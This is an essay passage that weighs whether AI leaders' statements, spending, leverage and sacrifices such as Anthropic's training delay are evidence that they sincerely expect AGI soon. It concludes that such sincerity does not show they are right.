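The critics are right that what a company's leaders say about AGI is weak evidence of what they believe. Suppose the leaders would say AGI is imminent 95% of the time if they believed it, and 80% of the time if they didn't, because saying so helps them raise money and recruit. Hearing them say it should then multiply the odds that they believe it by only about 1.2.

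Spending is better evidence, but it matters whose money is at risk. Take a $100 billion project that will return $400 billion if AI advances quickly and nothing if it doesn't. An owner who pays for all of it must think success is at least 25% likely to expect to break even. If lenders provide $80 billion, the shareholders risk only $20 billion and, if the project succeeds, keep $320 billion after repaying the loan. Ignoring interest, they need to think success is only about 6% likely. The more a company borrows, the weaker its spending is as evidence of its confidence, which is another reason to heed the Bank of England's warning.

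Anthropic has risked less of its investors' money than its commitments suggest. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Anthropic expects future customers to pay for most of its remaining commitments. Companies may also spend on an outcome they think unlikely if they would be ruined should a competitor achieve it first.

The most informative actions are those that require a sacrifice and would make little sense if AGI were far away. Anthropic's training delay is one, though six weeks is short and a reputation for caution has commercial value. Coefficient Giving's faster spending is another, since the funder earns no profit if AGI arrives and money it gives away in 2026 won't be available in 2040. Employees who ask for ways to slow their own companies also risk lowering the value of their shares.

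These actions are good evidence that many people sincerely expect very capable AI soon, which counts against the charge that short timelines are only a sales pitch. They are much weaker evidence that these people are right. Financial interest can bias people without making them lie, because someone whose career, shares or grants depend on AGI being close may examine the arguments against it less carefully. Such a person will spend money just as willingly as someone who has weighed the evidence well.
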